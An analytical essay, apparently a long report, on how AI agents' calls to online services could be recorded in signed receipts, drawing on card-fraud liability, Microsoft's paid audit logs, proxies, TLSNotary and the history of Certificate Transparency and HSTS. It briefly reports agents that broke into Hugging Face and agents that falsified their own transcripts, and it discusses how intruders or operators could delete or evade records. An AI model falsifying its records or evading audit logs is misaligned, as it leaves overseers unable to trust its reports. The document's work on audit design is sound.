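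Visa counted 392,000 US shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million by December 2018. Among merchants that had switched, losses from counterfeit cards were 76% lower at the end of that period. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, so the rule doesn't account for all of the change, but it gave shops a new reason to switch.

The change was also slow and uneven. Some shops had bought terminals but could not use them until a payment company certified them, and they paid for fraud in the meantime. Petrol stations, where replacing a pump's card reader is expensive, got extensions until April 2021. Some fraud moved to places the rule didn't cover. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

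A card network could apply the same idea to agents by ruling that a merchant without a signed receipt loses any dispute over an agent's purchase. For the careful airline in the earlier example to sign, signing had to be worth another $650,000 a year. If the airline would otherwise win half of its disputes, the rule would cost it that much once customers disputed $1.3 million of agent bookings a year, or 2,600 tickets at $500 each. An airline with few complaints could ignore the rule, but its customers would also have the least need for receipts.

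This is the most promising version of the commercial view, because card networks already decide who pays when a sale goes wrong. PayPal makes a related case for AP2, whose signed trail is meant to provide verifiable evidence in disputes. The approach fits x402 badly, because a stablecoin payment has no built-in way for the buyer's bank to take the money back, and few owners would argue over five cents.

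### When customers pay for logs

Services tend to sell records when customers will pay for them. Slack, the workplace messaging company, offers its programmable audit log only on its plans for large organisations. AWS gives customers a basic history of account activity, but has long charged $0.10 per 100,000 for recording more detailed events in CloudTrail. At that rate, the large service from the earlier example would collect about $31,500 a year for its 31.5 billion receipts. That would comfortably cover storage and signing in batches, but not the $95,000 cost of signing each receipt separately in secure hardware.

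In the best-known case of a company charging for logs, Microsoft later made some of them free. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud, using login tokens they had forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key. They got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the breach. The State Department noticed in June because it paid for Microsoft's premium audit logs, which recorded when someone opened a message, and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers on cheaper plans did not get those records.

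For more than a year, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had been urging Microsoft to widen access to its logs. On 19 July 2023, a week after the breach became public, Microsoft announced that it would give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. In February 2024 the government announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit product had the expanded logs, whatever plan they were on.

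The case gives the commercial view some support, since customers like the State Department will pay for good records, and the records can be worth the price. But customers had to choose their plan before they knew they would need the logs, and many chose the cheaper one. If receipts became a premium feature, large companies would probably buy them and most travellers would not. An operator that held the account with the service might be the only party able to buy receipts, and an operator with something to hide would not buy them.

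Microsoft changed its terms only after a serious breach, when the government was both a critic and a major customer. A single traveller with a wrong ticket doesn't have that influence. Similar pressure may work after agents cause an equally embarrassing incident, but that would be too late for the people harmed by it.

### Calls that nobody pays for

Payment can reward signing only when an agent pays for something. The agent that booked the Oslo flight may have made dozens of calls to compare fares, read the traveller's calendar and fill in passport details, and then paid once. AP2 would cover only the purchase. Claude's listed connectors are not allowed to transfer money, but they can delete files or send email, and a payment protocol would not produce receipts for those actions.

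Many other services charge by subscription. A background-check company might bill an employer monthly, and a receipt for that bill would not record what the company told the employer about any particular applicant. A trust premium or a rule about refunds wouldn't help the applicant either, because the applicant isn't the customer.

Services that sign for paid calls could also sign for free ones at little extra cost, because they would already have the keys and software. But x402's extension signs a receipt only after a payment, and free calls bring in no revenue to cover even a small cost. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not buying anything, so signing tied to payment would not have produced a receipt for what they did.

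## The view that records can be had without the service's cooperation

On the fourth view, agent activity can be recorded without getting services to sign anything. A platform rule, a law or a payment system produces receipts only if it gets services to sign, so if an agent calls forty services in a week, forty companies would each have to decide to issue receipts. A single recorder running alongside the agent can cover all forty from the day someone installs it. Whoever installs the recorder also gets the benefit, so nobody has to wait for others to go first, much as happened when SSH spread.

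The best evidence for this view comes from Dai and colleagues, who built a ledger that sat outside the harness and logged the harness's traffic with the model and the programs the harness started. They fixed the rules for comparing the ledger with the harness's own records before testing it on 84 runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. People and AI models who had only the harness's record did much worse on a similar set. The AI model best able to tell altered records from clean ones caught 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people caught 37%. The ledger needed about 230 lines of standard code, plus a short rule for each record format.

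Other methods put the recorder in different places.

| Method | Who holds the key | Who pays | Who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that the agent's calls pass through | Whoever runs the proxy, usually the operator | The same party | The same party |
| Receipt signed on the agent's side | The operator, and sometimes the party that delegated the task | Both, though signing costs little | The operator, or both together |
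| Log on the owner's machine | A recording program on that machine | The owner | The agent, or anyone with full control of the machine |
| Proof from an encrypted connection | A notary that joins the connection | Whoever wants the proof | A notary working with the operator |

The proxy and agent-side designs below come from Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Both are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

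### A proxy between the agent and the service

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a proxy that checks each of an agent's calls against a policy. The proxy allows the call, refuses it, limits its rate or holds it for a person's approval, then signs a receipt for the decision. The receipt gives the tool's name, the decision and the time. It must leave out the details of the request, but it can include a hash of them.

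In the Oslo booking, such a receipt could show that the proxy allowed a call to the booking tool, but not that the airline received the call or sold a ticket. Farley warns against treating permission as proof of action and suggests a second receipt after the call to record the result.

The agent can't forge these receipts as long as it can't reach the proxy's key. Waldrep, who develops a competing proxy called Pipelock, writes in *Mediator Receipts* that this depends on how the operator sets up the proxy, and that running it under the same user account as the agent removes the protection. Even with a proper setup, the operator still controls the key. A version with an independent signer is on Pipelock's roadmap but has not shipped.

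An operator can also delete receipts. If the receipts form a hash chain, a deletion in the middle leaves a mismatch, but a deletion at the end does not. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test on a log of 10,000 events, in which a hash chain alone revealed deletions at nine of ten positions and missed the one at the end. In the same experiment, someone who kept two versions of the log could show each to a different reader without detection, unless an outsider held a copy of the log's code.

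The proxy can remedy this by sending an outsider the number of receipts and the latest hash at regular intervals. If it did so every hour, an intruder who took over the proxy could hide at most the receipts from the hour before the takeover. But the intruder could still stop the proxy from recording anything new.

### Receipts signed on the agent's side

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which the agent signs a record of its own call. The record contains hashes of the input and output, whether the call succeeded, and how long it took. The party that delegated the task, which could be the owner or another agent, can add a second signature with its own key.

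The second signature makes it harder for an operator to invent a task that nobody delegated. Before signing, the delegating party should check that the tool's name and the hash of the input match what it asked for. This check works well when one agent passes another an exact request, but less well when a traveller asks for "a refundable ticket to Oslo", because the agent turns those words into a detailed request that the traveller never saw, leaving the traveller with nothing to compare the hash against.

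The second signature also doesn't mean that the signer saw the result. If the same company controls both keys, as it might when one of its agents delegates to another, both signatures come from one party. xkumakichi acknowledges this, and also that two separate parties could agree to sign a false record. The signed part includes a name for the tool, but this doesn't securely identify the service because two companies can use the same name.

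### A log on the owner's own machine

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware. Zhang's program, PunkGo, runs on the owner's computer and keeps a log built like a transparency log. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each one against the agent's permissions before recording it. The owner can require approval for some kinds of action.

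On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. This is ample for one person's agents. When Zhang edited an old entry directly in the database, the entry no longer matched its hash, so the check failed.

PunkGo records what agents report. When an agent calls an outside service, it makes the call itself and then submits hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo checks only their format. An agent could submit a false result, or make a call and never report it, unless the owner also blocked every other route to the internet. Someone with full administrator access could rebuild the whole log. PunkGo also doesn't log actions it rejects as outside the agent's permissions, so an owner couldn't tell from the log that an agent had repeatedly tried to open a forbidden folder.

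The biggest restriction is that the agent has to run on the owner's computer. Many people use agents that run on an operator's servers, and a log kept on the owner's computer can't record what those agents do.

### Proof of what a server sent

Almost every online service already protects its replies with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, but a saved copy of a TLS connection doesn't prove to an outsider what the service sent. The server and its client use the same secret key to authenticate data, so an operator that received the words "non-refundable" could replace them with "refundable" and compute a valid authentication code for the altered reply.

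TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, prevents this by splitting the key between the client and a verifier. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the two perform a joint calculation during the live connection, so the client never holds the whole key and can't forge a reply. To the server, the connection looks like any other. The client can later reveal the fare conditions and keep the passport number hidden.

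If the person who will need the proof can't take part at the time, a notary can take their place and sign a statement. The notary sees only encrypted data, its size and its timing. The traveller has to trust that the notary isn't working with the operator, so an operator that ran its own notary would prove very little. With an independent notary, the traveller could show someone else the airline's actual words, which a Sello receipt contains only as a hash.

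The method uses a lot of data. TLSNotary expected that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, each session would require these uploads:

- 25 MB for the session itself
- 10 MB for each kilobyte sent to the server
- 0.04 MB for each kilobyte received

A 1 KB request with a 100 KB reply would therefore need 25 + 10 + 4 = 39 MB, over 80,000 times the size of a Sello receipt. At $0.09 per gigabyte, the AWS rate used earlier, that costs about a third of a cent. This is trivial compared with the price of an airline ticket, but it is 7% of the price of a five-cent data lookup.

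Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, used proofs of this kind for agents' calls to outside services, with an overhead typically less than three times that of a direct call. They also built a trading agent that produced a proof for each decision. They treat the company hosting the agent as the main adversary but accept that it can withhold proofs, so their guarantees cover only the results it delivers.

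TLSNotary supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer 1.3, so it can't yet work with a server that accepts only 1.3. The roadmap of PSE, the research group behind the protocol, lists work on 1.3 as paused and a production release for the second half of 2026 (*TLSNotary*). PSE is also reviewing a faster mode in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes both approaches as working with an unmodified service.

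### When a content delivery network signs for a service

A content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare or Akamai, runs servers that stand between a website and its visitors. It usually decrypts the traffic to do its job, so it could sign receipts for the requests and replies that pass through. The airline would only have to switch the feature on, and the CDN would manage the keys and software for thousands of customers.

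This makes signing cheaper, but the service still has to consent. The careful airline and the small hotel site in the earlier example both expected receipts to cost them more in legal claims than they would gain, so both would decline even if the CDN signed for free. A CDN could sign by default or require its customers to accept signing, but either would make it a gatekeeper.

Having a CDN sign receipts would also concentrate trust, because anyone who got into its signing system could produce false receipts for all the services that used it. A traveller in a dispute with the airline might not consider the CDN neutral, since it works for the airline, though it would have little reason to lie about one ticket.

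A CDN's records have gaps too. They can show that a storage company replied that it had deleted a file, but not whether the file is gone. They also omit requests that reach the company's servers without going through the CDN.

### A hidden deletion request

Suppose an architecture firm hires an operator whose agent organises the firm's files at a storage company. An intruder takes over the operator's computers, sends the storage company a request to delete a folder of drawings, and removes the request from the operator's log. The storage company deletes the folder.

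| Record | Would it reveal the request? |
|---|---|
| Proxy run by the operator | No. The intruder can go round the proxy or stop it from recording. |
| Proxy run by an outside company | Yes, if only that company has the password to the firm's storage. |
| Receipt signed on the agent's side | No. The intruder doesn't create one, so the firm never gets a request for a second signature. |
| Log on the firm's machine | No. The agent runs on the operator's computers. |
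| Connection proof made by the operator | No. The intruder uses an ordinary connection. |
| Connection proof made by the firm | Yes, if the storage company shows its customers a history of deletions. |
| Receipt from the storage company or its CDN | Yes, if the company has agreed to signing and the receipt reaches the firm without passing through the operator. |

The outside proxy is the most useful of these for a firm that can't persuade the storage company to sign. The intruder could reach the files only through the proxy, which could hold any deletion until someone at the firm approved it. But the firm would have to trust the proxy company with access to all its files.

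The firm could also log in to its storage account and read the history. It wouldn't need cryptography to discover the deletion, but a TLSNotary proof would let it show an insurer what the page contained on that date, even if the storage company later changed the page. This only works if the operator's login can't erase the history.

### Whose side the signer is on

People who want services to sign object that most of these records come from a party that could forge them. Figuera assumes an adversary that controls the agent, the operator's computers and the network path between them. That adversary would also control any proxy inside the network, however well the proxy's key is protected. Figuera counts Farley's proxy and Pipelock among such proxies, and notes that Zhang assumes the opposite, that the owner controls the hardware. An independent notary avoids the forgery problem, but a dishonest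 operator can choose not to use one.

Records from the agent's side are also weak evidence against the service. Like an agent's signed request, they don't prove what the service received.

The reply is that these records exist now. Farley reports over 10,000 downloads a month across the packages that use the draft's format. Automated systems often account for many downloads, so the number of users may be much smaller. But no service had adopted Sello. In the deletion example, a firm that waited for the storage company to adopt Sello would have no receipt either.

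Many failures also don't involve a dishonest operator. Agents produced the falsified transcripts that METR found after the Hugging Face break-in, and a recorder that agents can't reach is a good defence against that. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator in their main tests, but they also found a partial check on a dishonest one. The model's provider keeps its own copies of calls to the model, and all 708 copies they retrieved matched the ledger byte for byte. The provider's copy would contain a deletion request that an intruder tricked the model into making, but not one that the intruder sent without using the model. The firm would also need access to the operator's account with the provider, and the check fails when one company is both provider and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

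A separate recorder is therefore probably good enough for a business that mainly worries about its own agents making mistakes, and it is much easier to get than receipts from every service. It usually isn't enough for a traveller who suspects the operator. This could make service receipts even harder to get, because the large customers best able to demand them may be satisfied with records they can make themselves.

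## Certificate Transparency: how Chrome got certificate authorities to publish

Certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, once had much the same reasons not to publish records as online services have now. A public list of every certificate would mainly help website owners and their visitors, while the authorities would have to supply it and have their own mistakes made public. They publish such a list anyway, under a system called Certificate Transparency, largely because Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting unlisted certificates. This is a strong precedent for the view that a gatekeeper can make companies sign, because some authorities lost the trust of browser makers over what the records showed.

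### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate that links its name to its public key. Each browser has a list of certificate authorities it trusts, and any authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any website. A break-in at one authority therefore threatens every site, including those that have never used that authority.

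In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fake certificates for many domains, including Google's. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* puts the number of fakes at over 500 and reports that attackers used them to intercept traffic from Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, but domain owners still had no reliable way to find out whether any other authority had issued a certificate in their name. A few months later it emerged that Trustwave, an American authority, had given a customer the means to create certificates for nearly any domain.

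Google opened the first public log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates that its web crawler had found. In June, the IETF published the design as RFC 6962. Google was a gatekeeper with its own reason to want certificates logged, because it wanted to know about fake ones for its websites. An agent platform has a weaker motive to demand receipts, because some of them would be evidence against the platform.

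### What the browser checks

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a log a precertificate, a near-copy that browsers won't accept.
2. The log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry to its public list. Under the original design, the log usually has 24 hours to do so.
3. The authority collects timestamps from other logs too, puts them all in the final certificate and gives it to the website.
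4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks that the timestamps carry valid signatures from logs it recognises. It doesn't contact the logs.
5. Website owners, researchers and monitoring companies read the logs. An owner who finds an unexpected certificate can ask the authority to revoke it, and browser makers can drop an authority that misbehaves.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so a single operator can't help an authority hide a certificate.

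This arrangement largely achieves completeness, which is hard to get from receipts. An attacker gains little from keeping a fake certificate off the logs, because Chrome would then reject it. But a receipt describes a call that has already happened. By the time the traveller's software looks for the airline's receipt, the airline has sold the ticket, which is valid with or without a receipt. A platform could refuse only the airline's next sale. AP2's signed checkout is more like a certificate, because the merchant has to produce it before the buyer approves the purchase.

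### Penalties that grew over time

Google began with a mild penalty for a small group of certificates and took more than three years to reach the rest.

| Start date | Certificates covered | What happened without proof of logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Extended validation certificates, in Chrome | Chrome hid the company's name but loaded the page |
| 1 June 2016 | Newly issued Symantec certificates, in Chrome | Chrome rejected the certificate |
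| Issued after 30 April 2018 | All public certificates, in Chrome | Chrome showed a full-page warning |
| Issued after 15 October 2018 | All public certificates, on Apple platforms | Apple's software did not trust the certificate |
| 4 February 2025 | All public certificates, in Firefox on desktop computers | Firefox refused the connection |

An authority issues an extended validation certificate after extra checks on the company requesting it, and Chrome used to display that company's legal name beside the web address. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a site that broke the 2015 rule lost this display, but its visitors saw no warning. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but most authorities waited until the month before the deadline to start putting timestamps in these certificates.

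Some certificate authorities barely reacted even then. Verizon's Cybertrust business left the timestamps out of 8,550 of the 8,556 extended validation certificates it issued between January 2015 and July 2018. SwissSign left them out of 90%, while DigiCert, a much larger issuer, left them out of only 0.1%. Websites could supply timestamps in other ways, so not every omission was a violation. But judging from these figures, a mild penalty, like a platform's warning label, can persuade the biggest companies and still leave holdouts.

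Google chose Symantec for the next step because the company had issued certificates improperly. Chrome rejected any new Symantec certificate that lacked proof that it had been logged. This put pressure on one large authority without exposing the whole web to mistakes in the rollout.

In October 2016 Google announced that the rule would cover every authority from October 2017, and it later moved the deadline to April 2018. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) reproduces the notice that Google sent to authorities in February 2018. Google warned that visitors to sites breaking the rule would see a full-page error, and that images or scripts from those sites would not load. It also asked the authorities to report their progress and to fix any problems by the end of March. The rule applied only to certificates issued after 30 April, so websites could keep using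 older ones. Chrome did not start blocking certificates that broke the rule until late July.

Böck (2018) pointed out in *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory* that a dishonest authority could escape the rule by backdating a certificate to before the cut-off date. The Chinese authority WoSign had already backdated some of its certificates. Websites could protect themselves by telling Chrome to require proof of logging for their domains, whatever the certificate's date. Chrome's current policy covers all public certificates, so backdating no longer helps.

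Apple followed within six months, which made Google's rule harder to avoid. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took much longer. Performance problems kept its trial version switched off for over a year, and its developers doubted that the security benefit justified the work. Firefox began enforcement on desktop computers with version 135, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Enforcement on Android phones followed that November, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025).

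By then the change was easy for everyone else. Keeler told website owners that sites working in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox. Mozilla requires the same number of timestamps as Google and takes its list of acceptable logs from Google's. Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, tells anyone who wants a new log accepted in Firefox to apply to Google, although Mozilla reserves the right to reject logs itself.

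### How much of the web complied

The best evidence on the rollout comes from Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019), in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*. Six of the eight authors worked at Google, so they were partly assessing their own employer's policy, but few outsiders could have collected the same data. They used:

- usage statistics from Chrome, which had over two billion installations, for users who had not opted out;
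- detailed error reports from users who had opted in;
- certificates that Google's crawler had recorded on three lists of websites, the largest with 1.94 million sites;
- the contents of 36 logs;
- 75 discussions in Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, three months before the general deadline, 71.1% of Chrome's HTTPS requests went to sites that met the policy. The share of connections was lower, at 63.2%, because one connection can carry many requests. Chrome then penalised non-compliance on only 15% of connections, so about three quarters of the compliant connections met the policy before Chrome required them to.

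Much of the early compliance was a response to the threat, so it does not show that the threat was unnecessary. The researchers looked for reasons why compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular domains might have adopted logging.

| Possible reason | Share of compliant sites |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare obtained the certificate and chose to log it | 42.4% |
| Symantec issued the certificate, so Chrome required logging | 26.8% |
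| The site had an extended validation certificate | 13.4% |
| GlobalSign issued the certificate and was preparing for the 2018 rule | 10.3% |

The groups overlap, but browser rules may account for up to half of the compliant sites. Cloudflare accounts for most of the others. It logged every certificate it served, although browsers required this for only a minority of its sites. Adoption across Chrome's traffic rose in 2015 and 2016, stayed flat for much of 2017, and rose again as the deadline approached.

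Enforcement caused little disruption. In the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required proof of logging on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those had it. The rule therefore affected about 0.2% of all HTTPS connections, and some of those would have been for only part of a page. Disruption was low because Chrome exempted old certificates. Six months before blocking began, more than a third of connections did not comply, so applying the rule to all certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web.

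Of the ten websites that still caused the most errors that week, eight belonged to governments, and all ten had certificates with no timestamps. Users clicked through 49.0% of Certificate Transparency warnings, compared with 28.2% of all the certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. In the help forum, people who had seen Certificate Transparency errors, many of them caused by a bug in Chrome, described switching to another browser, and one wrote that they were starting to like it.

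Google kept such losses small by waiting until nearly every certificate the rule covered would pass. An agent platform could copy this by announcing a date well in advance and applying the rule first to services that join its directory after that date.

### Why the authorities could comply

Each authority could cover all its customers with one change to its software. Website owners mostly just had to renew their certificates as usual. Stark and colleagues contrast this with HTTP Public Key Pinning, a feature that let a website tell browsers which public keys to accept. Each site had to set it up, and it was notoriously hard to get right. Few sites adopted it, and Google decided to remove it from Chrome.

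Certificates are also easy to check. They have a standard format, the browser has to examine them anyway, and verifying the timestamps took a median of 1.1 milliseconds. The check is strict enough to catch small errors. In March 2018, Doug Beattie of GlobalSign answered O'Brien's notice by saying that some of his company's timestamps were invalid because the final certificates listed certain items in a different order from the precertificates. GlobalSign had learned of this from an outside report and expected to fix it before the deadline.

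Authorities also had little choice but to comply, because few public websites would buy a certificate that failed in Chrome. The careless airline in the earlier example could refuse a platform's demand because 80% of the platform's travellers would book with it some other way. If refusing would lose it all $5 million of its profit from those travellers, it would sign despite the $2 million it expected to pay in claims. Chrome had roughly that much power over authorities, including those with the most to hide.

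An agent platform would have to deal with many more companies than Chrome did, each with its own software and kinds of calls. It could reduce the number by working through intermediaries such as content delivery networks. Cloudflare's part in Certificate Transparency shows how quickly an intermediary can bring in its customers. But those customers had little to lose from having their certificates logged, unlike airlines asked to issue receipts.

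### Who runs the logs and what they cost

Google paid for much of the early system. *These Three Companies Are Doing the Internet a Solid* reports that in 2018 it ran nine of the logs that Chrome recognised. Chrome's policy at the time required each certificate to have timestamps from at least one Google log and one log run by another organisation, so other organisations had to run logs too. DigiCert had opened the first log outside Google in 2013, and Comodo, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt followed between 2017 and 2019.

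Certificate authorities have a practical reason to help keep logs running, because they can't sell working certificates without logs to submit them to, but nobody has to run one. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says only that authorities "SHOULD" contribute to the health and diversity of the system, which in standards language is a recommendation.

Relying on a few logs was risky. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified one Google log and one Symantec log in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular domains (12% of those whose certificates met the policy) would have stopped complying.

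The volume of certificates later made the original design expensive. According to Aas, by 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. Aas estimated that its older logs cost nearly $1 million a year, a figure MerkleMap disputes. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded its database. The operators of several important logs also missed the 24-hour limit for publishing entries they had promised to add.

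The newer file-based design, called a "static" log, avoids this problem and cuts costs. It normally adds a certificate to the log before returning the timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer just a promise to add the certificate later. McPherrin reports that a single server comfortably handled submissions to each of Let's Encrypt's three trial logs, although Let's Encrypt issues most of the world's public certificates.

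Estimates of the saving are broadly consistent. IPng (2025), which runs static logs, estimates that they cost 2% to 10% as much as the older kind. benjojo, who runs the Tuscolo log with Valsorda on one machine, expects it to be around 50 times cheaper than established logs. Applied to Let's Encrypt's figure, these estimates imply a cost of about $20,000 to $100,000 a year. The estimates come from people who favour the new design, but Let's Encrypt has acted on the same view and now runs only static logs.

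Google moved to the new static logs gradually, as it had with the original requirement. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept them from March 2025 if a certificate also had a timestamp from an older type of log. That November, in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping this condition because three operators already had static logs that were approved.

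Certificates that resist attacks by quantum computers need much bigger signatures, and sending several with each connection would slow the web down. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Google's plan to avoid this by using Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority would put one signature on a public list that might cover millions of certificates, and each website would send only a short proof that its certificate is on the list. That proof would serve as the certificate, so an authority could not issue one without publishing it.

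Google and Cloudflare are already testing these certificates on real traffic. Google plans to bring in operators of existing logs in early 2027 and, by the third quarter, to settle the requirements for other authorities to join. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) asks organisations that join the tests to also run a mirror, which is a copy of other participants' lists. Some certificates will need a mirror's signature as well as the authority's, so an outsider would still have to confirm the record. A receipt scheme could likewise require its participants to help supply the checking capacity that everyone needs, which would answer the question of who runs its logs.

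### Domain names that companies wanted to hide

Certificate authorities and their customers objected to logging because it makes every domain name in a certificate public. A name can reveal an unannounced product or the layout of a company's internal network. Some organisations asked for redaction, which would log a certificate without the full domain name.

Symantec offered its customers an option of this kind, meant for private internal domains, but several large public websites selected it by accident. Chrome rejected the resulting timestamps. In September 2016, soon after the Symantec rule took effect, logging failures made up 1.2% of Chrome's certificate errors. Most of the sites fixed the problem quickly, and by mid-October the share had fallen to 0.3%.

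Google considered several proposals for redaction and rejected them all. It argued that anything that let honest companies hide names would also let attackers and bad authorities hide fake certificates. Companies that wanted privacy had to use one of the remaining options:

- A wildcard certificate covers every name one level below a given domain, such as mail.internal.example.com and wiki.internal.example.com, and reveals only the shared part.
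- A private authority can issue certificates that only the company's own computers trust, and these don't need logging.
- An administrator can turn off Chrome's check for chosen domains on computers that the company manages.

Authorities could also issue an unlogged public certificate to a customer who accepted that browsers would reject it, and Google did not treat this as a violation. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required authorities to send each precertificate to at least one log before issuing the certificate. An authority that skips this step risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. DigiCert (2026) announced that it would stop offering unlogged certificates on 1 June, two weeks before the rule took effect.

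Google could refuse to allow redaction because a public website already shows its certificate to every visitor. A record of someone's travel bookings or medical appointments is far more sensitive, which is why Sello encrypts receipts. But encryption also removes much of what makes Certificate Transparency effective, because only the owner could read an airline's receipts, whereas any researcher or competitor can search the certificate logs for an authority's mistakes. If an airline cheated a thousand travellers, each of them might think it had made a single error.

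### What the logs exposed

According to Google, logging revealed problems at a large number of certificate authorities, many of which had not known about them. The Certificate Transparency project, which has an interest in showing that the system works, gives several examples.

| Company | What came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A breach of its own internal policy on certificates | Facebook called for logging of all certificates |
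| WoSign and StartCom | Backdated certificates | They later lost browsers' trust |
| Symantec | Thousands of improperly issued certificates | All major platforms withdrew their trust |
| Certinomis | Numerous improperly issued certificates | It lost browsers' trust |

Symantec is the most important case for receipts. It was one of the largest authorities, issuing nearly half a million extended validation certificates between 2015 and mid-2018, and it had already been caught once issuing certificates improperly. It still submitted its certificates to the logs after June 2016, because Chrome would otherwise have rejected them. The records then helped to end its business as a trusted authority. The threat of refusal by a gatekeeper can therefore make a company publish evidence against itself, at least when the gatekeeper controls nearly all of the company's market.

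Publishing the evidence achieved more because browser makers acted on it. They removed bad authorities from their lists of trusted authorities, including a very large one. An agent's owner who finds that an airline's receipts don't match its bookings can complain or sue, but the airline will keep its other customers unless a platform, a card network or a regulator also responds.

### What still goes unchecked

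A signed timestamp shows that a log's operator promised to publish a certificate. The browser doesn't normally check that the operator kept the promise, so two dishonest operators could sign timestamps for a fake certificate and leave it out of their logs. Google initially guarded against this by requiring a timestamp from one of its own logs. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* describes the replacement for this requirement, a system for auditing timestamps that Google introduced in March 2021, about a year before dropping the requirement.

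Auditing is hard to do privately, because asking a log about a certificate can reveal which website someone is visiting. Firefox does not yet audit the logs. It treats the timestamps as extra signatures on the certificate, and Keeler described private auditing as future work. Asked about earlier criticism of the system, Keeler largely agreed that the design was complicated for the relatively weak security it provides in practice.

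Logs have also failed by accident. In February 2017, an outage at Amazon's cloud caused a log run by the company Venafi to publish two inconsistent versions of its list. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the problem, and Chrome disqualified the log, which affected fewer than 2,000 certificates. The Spanish certificate authority Izenpe lost its place as a log operator after it used its log's real signing key for testing and produced two versions of the log. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's automatic checks on whether logs are available, consistent and complete. Its security engineers take turns responding to problems, ideally within 24 hours.

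Chrome also stops enforcing the policy on any copy that has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of logs. This prevents old browsers from rejecting good certificates just because they don't recognise new logs, but it leaves people with the most outdated software without the protection.

Gaps also arise when monitoring services don't read every log. DeBlasio warned that these services would miss certificates if they couldn't read the static logs, and MerkleMap, which runs such a service, has refused to support static logs. Someone also has to preserve old records. Boneff (2026) announced in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that Google would shut down its copies of retired logs. Those logs remain available because Valsorda had archived them at the Internet Archive.

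Even a perfectly run log doesn't show whether the authority checked that its customer controlled the domain. Google and Facebook can watch the logs for certificates for their own domains, and Cloudflare offers its customers alerts. A fake certificate for a small shop's website would appear in the logs like any other, but if nobody was watching for that name, it could go unnoticed until it expired.

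## HSTS: a browser feature that websites could choose

Browser makers got certificate authorities to publish their certificates by rejecting unlisted ones. They let websites choose whether to use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which lets a site's owner require browsers to connect only over HTTPS. The major browsers all enforce HSTS for sites that ask for it, but none penalises a site for leaving it out. Its adoption therefore gives some idea of how many services would sign receipts if agent platforms supported receipts without requiring them. After more than a decade, about 31% of leading websites use HSTS, although it is free, takes one line of configuration and mainly protects a site's own customers.

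### How an attacker removes the encryption

Suppose a traveller on a hotel's Wi-Fi types an airline's web address without "https://". Browsers used to try an unencrypted HTTP connection first, and the airline's server would redirect them to HTTPS. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi can intercept that redirect, open an encrypted connection to the airline, and pass its pages to the traveller unencrypted, changing each "https" link to "http". The attacker can then read the traveller's password and card number, while the visit looks normal and encrypted to the airline. Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need a fake certificate.

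Researchers had long known about this attack, called stripping, but it became much easier in 2009 when Moxie Marlinspike released sslstrip, a program that automates it. *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* (Kranch and Bonneau, 2015) cites user studies in which more than 90% of people did not notice that the usual signs of encryption were missing.

Collin Jackson and Adam Barth had already proposed a defence in 2008. According to the notes of *HSTS Meetup 2016*, a meeting of browser makers and large websites, someone at PayPal suggested using it against sslstrip, and the company brought in Jeff Hodges to help turn it into a standard. Hodges, Jackson and Barth published the standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, in November 2012. PayPal had an obvious reason to pay for this work, since thieves could use its customers' stolen passwords to take money, but no service has a comparable reason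 to develop receipts.

### The header and the unprotected first visit

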